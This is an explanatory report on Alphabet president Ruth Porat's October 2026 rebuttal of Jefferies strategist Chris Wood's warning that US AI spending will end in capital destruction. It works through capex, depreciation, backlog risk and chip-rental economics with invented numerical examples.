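# Ruth Porat's reply to Jefferies' warning of AI capital destruction, October 2026

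## What happened at the summit, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 12 October 2026 Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, rejected a forecast that the artificial intelligence boom will most likely end in massive capital destruction in the United States. She was speaking on stage at *Fortune* magazine's Most Powerful Women Summit in Santa Barbara, California. The forecast came from Chris Wood, who heads equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. Capital destruction is his phrase for investment that never earns back what investors put in, even if the data centres it paid for remain useful. Alphabet expects to spend roughly $200 billion this year, most of it on computing for AI.

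Wood had already given much the same warning by late July, when IANS reported it in *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026). Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* also quoted his newsletter, *Greed & Fear*, on what its "base case has always been". His reason is that cheaper Chinese models will take market share from American ones. Many of these Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters (the learned numbers that make them work) and run them on their own machines. Wood calls them open-source.

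Wood repeated the forecast in almost the same words in his latest quarterly report, according to *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Both versions describe the outcome "in market terms". Wood is forecasting what will happen to investors' money, so a reader could accept the forecast and still expect AI to be enormously useful.

Bloomberg reported the forecast on Friday 9 October. The following Monday, Alyson Shontell, *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, asked Porat about it at the summit. Lake (2026) published the main account, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, that evening. Porat had already said that Alphabet was "capacity constrained", meaning that customers want more computing at current prices than the company can supply. She told Shontell it was illogical to say that strong demand had put Alphabet in that position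 "and yet you can't drive a return on it". She then said that to earn an attractive return, a company must add enough value for its partners that its own revenue grows, and must supply the computing efficiently.

In Lake's account, Porat's other well-known line from that day, "By the time you need it, it's too late", came separately from this answer, after Shontell asked what winning would look like for Alphabet. Porat was talking about building for the long run, and she traced the present spending to 2016, when Google changed its motto from "mobile first" to "AI first". Both remarks can be read as defending the spending, but only the first was a direct reply to Wood. Porat also repeated that Alphabet's spending would rise significantly in 2027. When Shontell pressed her on whether the industry had reached its peak, she said the opportunity "extends for quite some time".

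*Fortune* returned to the conversation twice that week. On 13 October, Brady (2026), in *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*, quoted Porat as saying that people must "collectively fortify the downside risk" of AI if they want the upside. Porat probably wasn't conceding to Wood, though the remark sounds that way. In Brady's account, she was talking about skilled trades, energy supply and public trust.

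The second piece, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026), was an essay by the questioner herself. Published on 17 October, it covered Wood's argument at greater length and added Shontell's own judgement that Alphabet can afford such long bets and might run a bigger risk by not making them, while many companies with less money are vulnerable. *Fortune*'s one-line description of the essay shortens Porat's sentence to "It's illogical to say we're in a capacity-constrained position". Read alone, this is a denial that Alphabet is short of computing. Porat meant that Alphabet is short of it, and that it is illogical to accept this and still doubt the return.

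### Porat and Wood

Porat came to Google in 2015 from the bank Morgan Stanley, where she was chief financial officer. She held the same post at Alphabet for nine years. According to Fortune's profile page *Ruth Porat*, she took her present title in September 2023 and kept the finance job until July 2024, when Anat Ashkenazi succeeded her. She now oversees Alphabet's investment arms GV and CapitalG, its real estate, and the younger businesses that the company calls Other Bets.

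Her job also covers the data centres. In a newer profile, also titled *Ruth Porat*, Fortune credits her with Alphabet's most consequential capital commitments, including the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025 and the much larger sum planned for 2026. She deals with the governments and communities where Alphabet builds, and in March 2026 she signed Google's pledge on electricity costs at the White House. Because she answers for these decisions, she has a reason to defend them when Wood forecasts that this kind of spending will be lost. Her role also gives her knowledge of Alphabet's orders and costs that no outside strategist can have.

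Wood is an equity strategist at Jefferies in Hong Kong. In *Greed & Fear*, which many fund managers follow, he advises investors on how to divide their money among countries and industries. As Austin reported in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble* (2025), he warned of the dotcom boom, Japan's credit bubble and the American housing bubble before many of his contemporaries did. That record is a reason to consider his current warning, but Austin doesn't report how many of his warnings proved wrong, so it is limited evidence that he is right this time.

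He has been sceptical of the AI buildout for at least a year. At another *Fortune* event, in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, he described an "AI capex arms race" that began when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2023. He argued that the profits so far had gone to companies that sell chips and build data centres, and he could not see who would make money from using them. He had recently sold his own shares in the chipmaker Nvidia after a fivefold gain, and by then his AI investments were mostly in China.

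Wood's published advice leans the same way. Outlook Money reported that he prefers companies supplying AI infrastructure to the giants buying it, and that he expects India to gain if investors move out of AI shares. China Money Network's *Jefferies Raises India Bet and Trims Taiwan* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Jefferies recommended that investors in Asia outside Japan hold 15% of their money in India, against 13.3% in the benchmark index, and 23% in chipmaking Taiwan, against 26.4%. If AI shares fall, that advice will look good. Wood and Porat therefore both have money and reputation at stake on opposite sides of this argument, and both have been open about it.

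Wood was also uncertain about timing. In the same November issue of *Greed & Fear*, he wrote that markets were trading as if AI spending had already peaked, although there was no clear evidence of this yet. He left open whether investors were seeing the top of the cycle or a "mid-cycle correction".

### How money moves through a data centre

Alphabet is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are others. Shontell wrote that analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend a combined total of over $720 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The analysts' estimates, compiled by Bloomberg, date from July, before the companies reported their third-quarter results. Jefferies used a slightly lower figure that month, about $695 billion for the four largest American hyperscalers.

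This money is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, in this case data centres, servers, chips and networking equipment. Companies account for it differently from wages or electricity, and this difference causes much of the confusion about AI profits. An invented example shows how.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $120 million and pays the whole bill in one quarter. Its accountants expect the centre to last six years, so once it opens they spread the cost over 24 quarters, subtracting $5 million from profit in each. This charge is called depreciation. If customers pay $12 million a quarter to use the machines, and power and staff cost $4 million, the company reports a quarterly profit of 12 − 4 − 5 = $3 million. It takes in more cash than that, $8 million after power and staff, because it has already paid for the centre and depreciation involves no further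 payment.

Demand is strong, so the company spends the next quarter building a second centre just like the first. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, is 8 − 120 = −$112 million that quarter. Reported profit is still $3 million because depreciation on the second centre doesn't begin until it opens. The third column below shows that quarter.

| One quarter, $ million | Building the first centre | First centre running | First running, second being built | One centre running, prices halved |
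|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Running costs | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cash from operations | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Capex | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | −120 | 8 | −112 | 2 |

Something like this happened at Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026. Lake reports capex of $44.9 billion and free cash flow of negative $5.9 billion, the first negative quarter in the company's two decades on the stock market. Operations must therefore have brought in about $39 billion. That quarter, Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations, earned $8.8 billion in operating profit. These figures are consistent, and the negative free cash flow doesn't prove that the spending is failing.

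The last column is closer to what worries Wood. Over six years at full price, the invented centre takes in 24 × 8 = $192 million, well over its cost. If prices halve after two years, the company collects $64 million in the first eight quarters and $32 million in the remaining sixteen. The total is $96 million, which is $24 million less than the centre cost. This is capital destruction on a small scale, even though the machines were busy throughout, customers benefited from lower prices, and free cash flow was positive in every quarter after the centre opened.

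The price that matters for AI is largely the price of a token, the unit of text companies use to measure and charge for the use of a model. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. If a rival offers similar answers for fewer dollars per million tokens, the owner of an expensive data centre may have to lower its prices too, unless its own costs fall as fast or it sells something the rival can't match.

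Reported profit also depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. If the chips in the example wear out or become obsolete after four years instead of six, depreciation should have been $7.5 million a quarter and profit only $500,000. The company would have overstated its profits in its early years. It would also collect just $128 million before having to replace the chips, barely more than they cost.

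A long contract can protect the owner from falling prices. Suppose one customer agrees at the outset to pay $12 million a quarter for all six years. The company then has a backlog of $288 million, which is contracted revenue it has yet to earn by providing the service. Companies report this in their accounts under "remaining performance obligations". Each quarter $12 million moves from the backlog into revenue, and if market prices halve, the customer bears the loss. The protection lasts only as long as the customer can pay. Some of the largest customers for AI computing are AI labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose main business is developing models, and their ability to pay depends on how much money they can raise or earn.

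### Where they disagree

Porat and Wood could agree that customers want more computing than Alphabet can supply today. They would still disagree about whether the customers now waiting will pay enough, for long enough, to cover equipment that has to bring in revenue for years. They would also disagree about whether Alphabet really has to build before the orders arrive, what it loses if it builds too much, how much of the demand depends on a couple of AI labs, and whether those labs can pay what they have promised. Cheap Chinese models might lower the price of tokens faster than Alphabet can cut its costs, or they might bring in enough new users to fill its data centres anyway.

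Wood's forecast covers the whole United States, including lenders and smaller companies with far less income than Alphabet, while Porat answered from Alphabet's position. Both could turn out to be right if Alphabet earns a decent return while other American investors lose heavily, so it matters whose money is at risk in each part of the buildout.

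## What did Chris Wood warn of?

Wood's October argument starts with cheap Chinese AI models and ends with losses for American investors. It can be broken into five steps, of which the early ones are largely observations and the later ones are forecasts.

1. Chinese open-weight models come close to the best American ones at far lower prices. This is an observation, although the closeness is an estimate. 龙 reports that Wood put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 95% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
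2. Customers therefore treat the models as interchangeable, and prices fall. Some of this has happened. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out in July. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported that OpenAI was cutting the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned increase. It is still a forecast that most customers will stop caring whose model they use. Prices can also fall because models get cheaper to run.
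3. The AI labs then can't pay for the computing they have ordered. This is a forecast. Wood's evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the backlog at four large cloud companies, and that neither makes a profit.
4. Lenders and shareholders stop financing the buildout. This is also a forecast. By October investors wanted slightly more interest on some hyperscalers' bonds than in June, but the hyperscalers had already sold more bonds in 2026 than in the whole of 2025.
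5. The loss falls mainly on American capital. This follows fairly directly if the rest is right, because American companies are doing most of the spending. Foreigners own plenty of American shares and bonds, though, and chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan would lose orders.

An unprofitable lab may also default while its sales are still growing if investors stop providing funding, because it has to pay for some of its computing with money it has raised. Jefferies described a similar risk in June. As ANI reported in *Jefferies Warns AI Malinvestment, Not Chip Supply, Could End Tech Rally* (2026), the bank feared "a sudden unwillingness to fund these investments", which circular deals would make worse. Its example was Nvidia financing OpenAI so that OpenAI could buy Nvidia's chips.

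By October, Wood thought lenders, more than shareholders, would decide when the AI boom ended. He compared it with Thailand in 1997. In his view, the Thai economic miracle ended because creditors noticed a problem, and disappointing productivity played little part.

An American ban on Chinese open-weight models would weaken an early step in Wood's argument, because it could keep prices up in the United States, and the labs might then be able to pay after all. Wood has considered such a ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had recently called for slower development of the most advanced AI on safety grounds. Speculating about their motives, Wood suggested that a coordinated pause might really protect their companies from competition, especially if a ban on open-weight models followed. He also wondered whether computing had become too expensive for them, or demand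 had started to level off.

### Three things "capital destruction" could mean

Share prices could fall, the money spent could earn a poor return, or the data centres could stand idle. Each can happen without the others, though people often talk about them as one event. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre it plans to run for six years.

- The centre is busy for six years and brings in $150 million after running costs. Investors had expected $200 million, so the company's shares fall, even though the investment paid off.
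- The centre is just as busy, but prices drop and it brings in only $80 million. The company has lost $20 million on it. Its shares rise anyway, because its advertising business is doing well.
- The centre brings in $150 million in four years. The company then switches it off two years early because newer chips do the work for less. The machines are idle, but the investment has paid off, and the shares don't move because investors saw this coming.

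Wood seems to use "capital destruction" mainly to mean a poor return on investment. In June, Jefferies described the danger as investors suddenly realising that the hyperscalers and labs "will not be able to make a return on their investment". He probably expects share prices to fall as a result, since he describes the outcome "in market terms". IANS went further and wrote of capital destruction "in the US stock market", but those are the reporter's words.

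Idle data centres fit his argument less well, because the June note implied that they would stay in use. It relied on the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total demand for its inputs rises. China Money Network's *China’s Cheaper AI Models Challenge Western Leaders in the Enterprise Market* (2026) summarises the prediction that cheaper AI would spread to more businesses and increase sales of servers and memory chips.

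The same note quoted feedback that companies were moving AI work from the public cloud to their own servers. If many do this, memory makers could sell more chips than ever while some of the hyperscalers' big data centres go unused.

### The comparison with 2008

Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could keep paying only if house prices kept rising and they could refinance. When prices fell, many defaulted, and the losses spread to banks and investors who had bought securities backed by the loans. Wood thinks the hyperscalers are making a similar mistake by relying on tenants' promises to pay later when they build data centres. He describes this as unsecured lending, concentrated among tenants that are still burning cash.

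OpenAI and Anthropic resemble subprime borrowers in one important respect. They may need to raise more money to meet their commitments, much as those borrowers needed to refinance. Investors will provide it most readily while the labs' valuations are rising.

Rising valuations can also hide the risk, as rising house prices did. Several hyperscalers own stakes in AI labs, and when a lab's valuation rises, they record the gain as profit. Wood calculated that the combined annual profits of four hyperscalers grew by $222 billion to $581 billion in the year to June 2026, while their non-operating income, which consists mainly of such paper gains, grew by $224 billion. Without that income, their combined profit would have been roughly flat. Wood takes this as a sign of financial engineering, in which a hyperscaler invests in a lab, the lab buys computing from the hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler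 books a profit on the lab's higher valuation. His calculation is a good reason to distrust total profits, but it doesn't show that the cloud businesses are failing. Google Cloud's operating profit, for instance, excludes these gains.

Another similarity is debt that is hard to see. In The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), Sa-Pyung Sean Shin describes Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre. Meta owns 20% of it and the private lender Blue Owl owns 80%. Bonds with a term of about 24 years fund it, so Meta avoids most of the upfront cost and keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Shin argues that the industry has forgotten a lesson of 2008.

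The comparison is weaker where Wood treats the backlog as a loan. A mortgage lender has already handed over the money, whereas a hyperscaler has yet to provide most of the service in its backlog and can rent the machines to someone else if the customer stops paying.

The hypothetical data centre from the first section shows the difference. It cost $120 million to build and costs $4 million a quarter to run. Suppose its only customer agrees to pay $12 million a quarter for six years but goes bankrupt after two, wiping out $192 million of backlog. A new tenant then pays half the price for the remaining four years. After running costs, the owner collects $64 million from the first tenant and $32 million from the second. The total of $96 million is $24 million less than the centre cost to build, but that shortfall is only an eighth of the lost backlog. Half price may be optimistic, because a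 big lab would most likely fail when other companies also had too much computing to rent out.

Borrowing makes the same shortfall much more dangerous. If the owner had borrowed $100 million of the cost, the $96 million wouldn't repay the debt even before interest. The owner would lose its whole investment, and the lender would lose money too. This is why Wood sees more risk in the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and often buy them with borrowed money. Many banks were in a similar position in 2008, with little capital of their own and debts they constantly had to renew. Alphabet's large advertising income means it can survive a bad investment that would bankrupt a neocloud.

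AI investors are worse off than mortgage lenders were in one respect. AI chips lose much of their value within several years, while a house left empty that long can still be sold as a home. Hyperion's bonds will probably outlast several generations of chips.

The damage could also reach people who own no AI investments. *Why the AI boom may pose more peril to US markets* (2026), a New York Times analysis in The Business Times that also uses 2008 as a guide, reports that demand for data-centre loans is helping to drive up interest rates. But higher borrowing costs are much less serious than a banking crisis. Wood's comparison is more useful as a warning about who has promised to pay whom than as a reason to expect a collapse on the scale of 2008.

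### From June to October

GLM-5.2, a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai, prompted Wood's June note. He admitted he was "no expert", but he had heard from better-informed people that it nearly matched Anthropic's models for corporate customers at a quarter of the cost per token. He expected Anthropic's growth to slow. He also saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing", and he used the note to buy more shares in memory-chip makers. The phrase "capital destruction" doesn't appear in ANI's account, but Wood already feared that investors would never get their return.

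A month later Wood called massive capital destruction his base case. Kimi K3 had just come out, and he now wrote that China had become "a technological peer to the US in AI". He also warned that the boom increasingly relied on debt. IANS reported his view that American shares had probably passed their peak as a proportion of world markets. He called the timing of investors' worries about returns "the key issue".

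The October quarterly added most of the financial argument: the comparison with 2008, the dependence on two labs, the doubts about hyperscalers' profits and the claim that credit markets would end the boom. According to 龙, Wood also expected a major reset of the AI story in the fairly near future. He still described capital destruction as the longer-term outcome. The two forecasts are separate, because a reset could come soon even if the spending paid off over ten years.

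Spending forecasts rose as Wood's warnings became more detailed. In July, Open Magazine reported a projection that the four largest hyperscalers would spend $870 billion in 2027. By October, the consensus Wood cited was $993 billion, and he asked whether they would spend that much. He has preferred the hyperscalers' suppliers since 2023.

Wood claimed that he had always expected capital destruction, and his earlier warning about overinvestment makes that easy to believe. In September 2025, Motilal Oswal's *Jefferies analyst warns of AI stock market bubble* (2025) quoted him predicting a "massive overinvestment bust". It is less clear that he always expected Chinese models to cause the destruction. At his talk in Kuala Lumpur that November, as Austin reported it, he praised Chinese companies for concentrating on practical applications, but his main complaint about the Americans was that fear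 of disruption had driven them all into the same expensive business. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) was already arguing that month that cheap Chinese models raised the risk of an American AI bubble.

### A forecast without a date

Wood has given no date for any of this, and no probability beyond "most likely", which can mean less than 50%. If there are four possible outcomes, for example, the most likely one could have a probability of 40%.

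His argument also depends on several forecasts all coming true, so a reader could find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If each of the last four steps had an 80% chance once the steps before it had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% is invented, and investors could lose their money in other ways, for example if AI turned out to be less useful than they hoped.

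Wood gave no date for the bust, so although it hasn't come, his warning can't be counted as either a miss or a success. When he gave the warning in September 2025, the big technology companies were planning to spend about $350 billion that year. They are now spending roughly twice as much. The blog West Coast Stat Views, in *Yesterday's Alarmism is Tomorrow's Consensus*, quotes FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, describing his warnings as "a sum of all fears in one simple, easily ignorable package".

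There seems to be no list of Wood's false alarms to compare with his well-known successes, but his AI calls allow a partial check of his record. Wadhwa's *How to play the artificial intelligence theme in markets* reported Wood's view in 2023 that AI was "on the foothills of the next bubble". Nvidia was then one of his core holdings, although it traded at 41 times sales. He sold the shares in 2025, after they had risen fivefold. This was an excellent call, and he made it by staying invested in something he expected to become a bubble.

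His timing in 2026 was worse, at least at first. In late June he put 4% of his global portfolio into each of the memory makers Hynix and Kioxia, and added to his holding in Samsung. On 28 July South Korea's main share index fell by nearly 11%, with Samsung and Hynix among the biggest losers. That fall alone doesn't show that his purchases lost money overall.

Since October, Wood has written more about where investors should move their money than about how the boom will end. Business Today's *AI stock rout* (2026) reports that in early November, after chip shares had fallen sharply, he raised India to 14% of his Asian portfolio outside Japan and cut South Korea and Taiwan. His note of 12 November presented India as a natural destination for money leaving AI shares, though EconoTimes' *Jefferies Strategist Sees India Gaining If AI Investors Rotate* (2026) adds that he thought a renewed clash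 involving Iran could hurt Indian shares. A week later he raised India to 15%, for a total increase of three percentage points. Because this portfolio holds no American shares, that increase, though modest for someone who expects massive capital destruction, is little evidence of how much Alphabet or Microsoft stock he would sell.

The November sell-off doesn't show whether Wood is right. He would expect share prices to fall, but they can also fall when an investment is merely less profitable than people hoped. In his note of 26 November, he made a broader complaint. According to Business Today's *India's stock market healthier than America's, says Jefferies' Christopher Wood* (2026), he prefers India's market partly because it depends less on passive investing, in which funds buy the shares in an index without judging each company. He could be right about passive investing even if the AI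 spending pays off.

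## Does a shortage of computing capacity show that it will earn a return?

According to Lake, Porat thought it illogical to say that strong demand had left Alphabet short of capacity "and yet you can't drive a return on it". She wasn't claiming that a shortage guarantees a return, because a company could be short of capacity without meeting her two conditions: adding value for its partners and supplying the computing efficiently.

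If her words are taken literally, Porat rejected the view that no return is possible. Wood doesn't hold that view, since some companies could do well under his forecast. To answer him, she would need to make the stronger argument that new capacity will probably pay for itself because customers are already waiting for it.

### From waiting customers to a profit

The stronger argument has four premises.

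1. Customers want more computing at today's prices than Alphabet can supply.
2. If Alphabet builds more, they will buy it at roughly those prices.
3. Those prices cover the cost of supplying it, including a share of what the equipment cost.
4. Prices stay high enough, for long enough, to pay back the whole cost of the equipment.

The second premise is safe for a small addition of capacity. If Alphabet opened one more data centre tomorrow, waiting customers would probably fill it at current prices. The premise is less safe for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of new data centres, especially when Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are building too.

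A shortage of computing capacity doesn't show that the capacity will earn a return. A restaurant that charges $10 for meals that cost it $20 to make can have a queue every night and lose money on every customer. Alphabet doesn't seem to be selling capacity at a loss, since Google Cloud makes an operating profit even after depreciation. A shortage can also mean that the seller could charge more, which helps Porat's case.

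Alphabet's own teams compete with its customers for computing, which complicates even the first premise. Porat mentioned demand "across our platform" as well as from businesses and governments. Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, told a conference in March 2026 that about half of that year's machine-learning computing, or slightly more, would go to Google Cloud (Alphabet transcript, 2026). The rest is for Alphabet's own uses, such as Search, YouTube and the research lab Google DeepMind. On the July earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Alphabet first sets aside what it needs to develop leading AI models (AllMind transcript, 2026).

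A DeepMind researcher who wants more chips for an experiment adds to the shortage but doesn't pay Alphabet, so that demand is weak evidence of what customers will pay. But paying customers also face a shortage. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai told analysts that Cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a shortage in 2026 is evidence about prices that year, but a data centre that opens then has to earn money into the 2030s.

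### A cluster that is never idle

Suppose a company buys a cluster of AI chips for $100 million and runs it for five years at a cost of $10 million a year. Customers pay $45 million to use it in the first year, and they keep every chip busy for all five years.

If rental prices never change, the cluster takes in $225 million. After $50 million in running costs, $175 million is left, which is $75 million more than the cluster cost. Now suppose rental prices fall 30% a year instead.

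| Year | Revenue, $ million | Running costs | Left after running costs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 10 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 10 | 21.5 | 56.5 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 10 | 12.1 | 68.6 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 10 | 5.4 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 74.8 |

The cluster now earns about $125 million in total, or $75 million after running costs. The company loses $25 million even though the cluster is never idle. By the fifth year the chips are still fully booked, but their revenue barely covers electricity and upkeep.

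With depreciation of $20 million a year, the company would report a profit of $15 million in the first year and $1.5 million in the second, then a loss of about $8 million in the third. An executive speaking in the first year could truthfully say that customers were queueing and that the cluster was profitable. Alphabet's depreciation is still catching up with its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, depreciation was 49% higher than a year earlier, while capex was 114% higher, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

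The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. The cluster breaks even if they fall about 20% a year, but for investors to earn 8% a year, prices could fall only about 14% a year.

The return also depends on how long the shortage lasts. If prices hold for one more year before falling by 30% a year, the cluster earns $109 million after running costs, turning a loss of $25 million into a gain of $9 million. The shortage Porat describes is therefore worth a lot to a company that already has its machines running.

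A shortage helps a company less if its machines arrive just before the shortage ends, because they spend the least time running while capacity is scarce. This matters when spending is growing fast. Alphabet's quarterly capex has more than doubled in a year, so a large part of its investment is in equipment that is new or not yet running. The chips it bought in 2024 could earn an excellent return while the much larger number it buys in 2027 earn a poor one.

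### How Porat could answer

Porat could reply that Alphabet doesn't sell all its computing at the current market price. Many customers sign contracts for several years. If one customer had agreed to rent the whole invented cluster for the first three years at $45 million a year, and the company had rented it out at market prices for the last two, the company would have gained $11 million instead of losing $25 million.

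Customers know this too, and many will ask for a discount in return for a long commitment. At 10% off, the company would lose about $2 million. By the third year, the customer would be paying about $40 million for something that cost $22 million elsewhere. A healthy business would probably keep paying, but one running out of cash would have a strong reason to renegotiate or default.

Google Cloud's contracts run for years. In July, Ashkenazi said Alphabet expected to turn just over half of its $514 billion backlog into revenue within 24 months, which leaves nearly half for later. Part of the backlog is one-time sales of complete systems of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but she said most of it was ordinary cloud contracts.

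Existing customers were also using over 50% more than they had committed to buy, according to Pichai, as quoted in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026). This is better evidence than a long waiting list, because customers can join several waiting lists at once, while these customers were already using the service.

Porat's other condition, efficiency, could also produce a return. In the example, the company would do better to get more work out of each chip than to trim its electricity bill. Trimming the bill wouldn't be enough, since the company would have to halve its running costs from the first day just to break even. Alphabet has been getting more work out of its chips. In April Pichai said the cost of core AI responses in Search had fallen by more than 30% since an upgrade to Gemini 3, one of Google's AI models, and he credited both hardware and engineering.

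Better software lets chips that Alphabet already owns do more work, whereas better chips make its new data centres more competitive but reduce the value of its old ones. Pichai also said in April that the new TPU 8i, a chip for running finished models, gives 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, which means the same work costs about 44% less. If rivals can buy chips that are just as good, anyone renting out the older generation will have to cut prices.

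A better defence, I think many investors would agree, is that Alphabet can use the machines itself.

Ashkenazi stressed in March that the company can move TPU capacity wherever it is needed. If cloud customers left, Search or DeepMind could take over their chips, whereas a neocloud would have to find another customer. The chips would stay in use, but they would earn a good return only if the extra computing brought in more advertising or subscriptions.

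### Chip rents and token prices

The price in the cluster example is what a customer pays to rent a chip for an hour, which people often confuse with the price of tokens. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, the rent comes to 30 cents per million tokens. If new software doubles the chip's output, the rent per million tokens falls to 15 cents, although the chip still earns $3 an hour.

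Falling token prices therefore don't prove that data centres are earning less. If software cuts the computing needed per answer by 30%, the invented cluster can produce about 43% more answers. Its owner can then cut the price per answer by 30% and still earn $45 million, as long as customers buy all the extra answers. Demand for Google's models has recently grown by more than that. Direct use by customers' software rose from 10 billion tokens a minute to 16 billion and then to about 22 billion over two quarters, according to Pichai's figures in April and July.

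The best test of the fourth premise would be to track the hourly rent of one type of chip as it ages. Much of the public evidence is about whether old chips are in use, not how much they rent for. CIO Dive reported that Nvidia said its cloud chips were sold out in the quarter to October 2025. VectorShift's summary of the same earnings call adds that the older Hopper and Ampere chips were fully in use. Ampere dates from 2020, so this is good evidence that some AI chips remain useful for five years. But the invented cluster was also fully in use in its fifth year, when it earned less than $1 million after running costs.

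The evidence on rents in 2026 is indirect, but it mostly suggests they were high in the middle of the year. Alphabet was planning to rent computing from other companies, and Pichai said the cost over a few months "may be very high". On the same call, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether rising supply-chain costs would reduce the return on capacity built in 2027. Pichai replied that Alphabet's prices reflect higher input costs, and that customers were renewing long-term deals "with exceptional demand". He gave no hourly rates, so his answer can't be compared with the 14% or 20% a year in the example.

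The big contracts reported this year don't provide a rate either. 李, in *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求*, an article on Wallstreetcn, mentions a three-year, $45 billion deal for Anthropic to use SpaceX's computing capacity. That is $15 billion a year, but we can't work out what Anthropic pays per chip without knowing the number and type of chips.

### How strong is the evidence of a shortage?

Alphabet's executives have described a shortage all year. *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in February Pichai expected the company to be "supply constrained" throughout 2026 and listed power, land and supply chains as limits. In March, Ashkenazi said that Google Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than supply. Pichai repeated the point in April and July, and Porat in October.

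They all have a reason to say this, because a shortage makes high spending look prudent. But they were speaking to investors, who could hold them to it later, and the company's behaviour fits what they said. In July, Ashkenazi announced that Alphabet would use more outside capacity as a "bridging strategy" until its own was ready. Kataria (2026) noted in *Alphabet postQ* that this capacity cost more than Alphabet's own and that management expected it to reduce margins. Alphabet would have little reason to pay for it if many suitable machines of its own were idle.

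Pichai explained why an expensive rental could still make sense. If a large customer needs computing now and is willing to sign for several years, Alphabet could serve it from rented machines for six months, perhaps at a loss, then move it to cheaper machines of its own and profit over the whole deal. The plan is reasonable, but the profit comes in the later years, when prices and the customer's finances are hardest to predict.

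The cost doesn't seem to have hurt Google Cloud much so far. Its operating margin was 35.6% in the second quarter and about 36.2% in the third, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). The same article reports that Intel couldn't fill every order in the third quarter because packaging materials, memory and other components were scarce. So shortages among suppliers were still holding back the industry in the autumn.

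Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Some of that inventory is unsold TPU systems, according to EconoTimes. This probably doesn't mean demand is weak, because Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet builds these systems ahead of delivery under signed agreements, with most of the revenue due in 2027.

Alphabet sells its chips even though it is short of computing capacity. Pichai said that putting TPUs in customers' own data centres helps Alphabet balance outside demand against its own needs. If Alphabet is short of power and buildings as well as chips, a customer who has both can start using a TPU sooner. A sale also passes the risk of falling rents to the buyer.

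Other companies have computing to spare, which is a more serious problem for Porat's argument. Alphabet can rent outside capacity only if somebody has it to offer. 李 reports that in July Meta was negotiating to rent up to $10 billion worth of computing to Anthropic over two years. Jefferies saw this as a sign that big technology companies were looking for outside customers to fill their data centres. It could equally mean that Anthropic was short of computing and willing to pay Meta well for it.

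The most direct evidence against a shortage comes from the same Jefferies report. In September 2026, the firm Swerve Research Technologies measured how long requests to Anthropic's servers queued and built a congestion index from the results. It concluded that use of the servers had fallen 26% from its peak in January and February.

This figure is limited because it covers one AI lab and compares September with the busiest moment of the year. Waits also get shorter when a company adds servers or improves its software, and Anthropic had signed several large deals for more computing capacity. The rate of use could therefore fall even as the number of requests grows. 李 notes that the index doesn't translate directly into revenue.

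Waiting times are also a poor guide to how busy servers are. In the simplest textbook queue, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time. If the server is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u* / (1 − *u*) times the average handling time. At 95% use, that is 19 times the handling time. If the wait then falls by 26%, use has fallen only to about 93%. If use falls by 26%, to about 70%, the wait shrinks by nearly 90%. Anthropic's system is far more complicated, but the result depends on how Swerve converted waits into use.

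The index still deserves some weight because it comes from outside the companies that sell computing. Shontell pointed to another possible sign in October, when new financial figures suggested that Anthropic's growth might have flattened. Neither contradicts Alphabet's account of its own shortage, since one lab can have spare capacity while Google Cloud has a waiting list. But Anthropic is a large customer of Google Cloud, so a lasting fall in its needs would eventually shorten that list.

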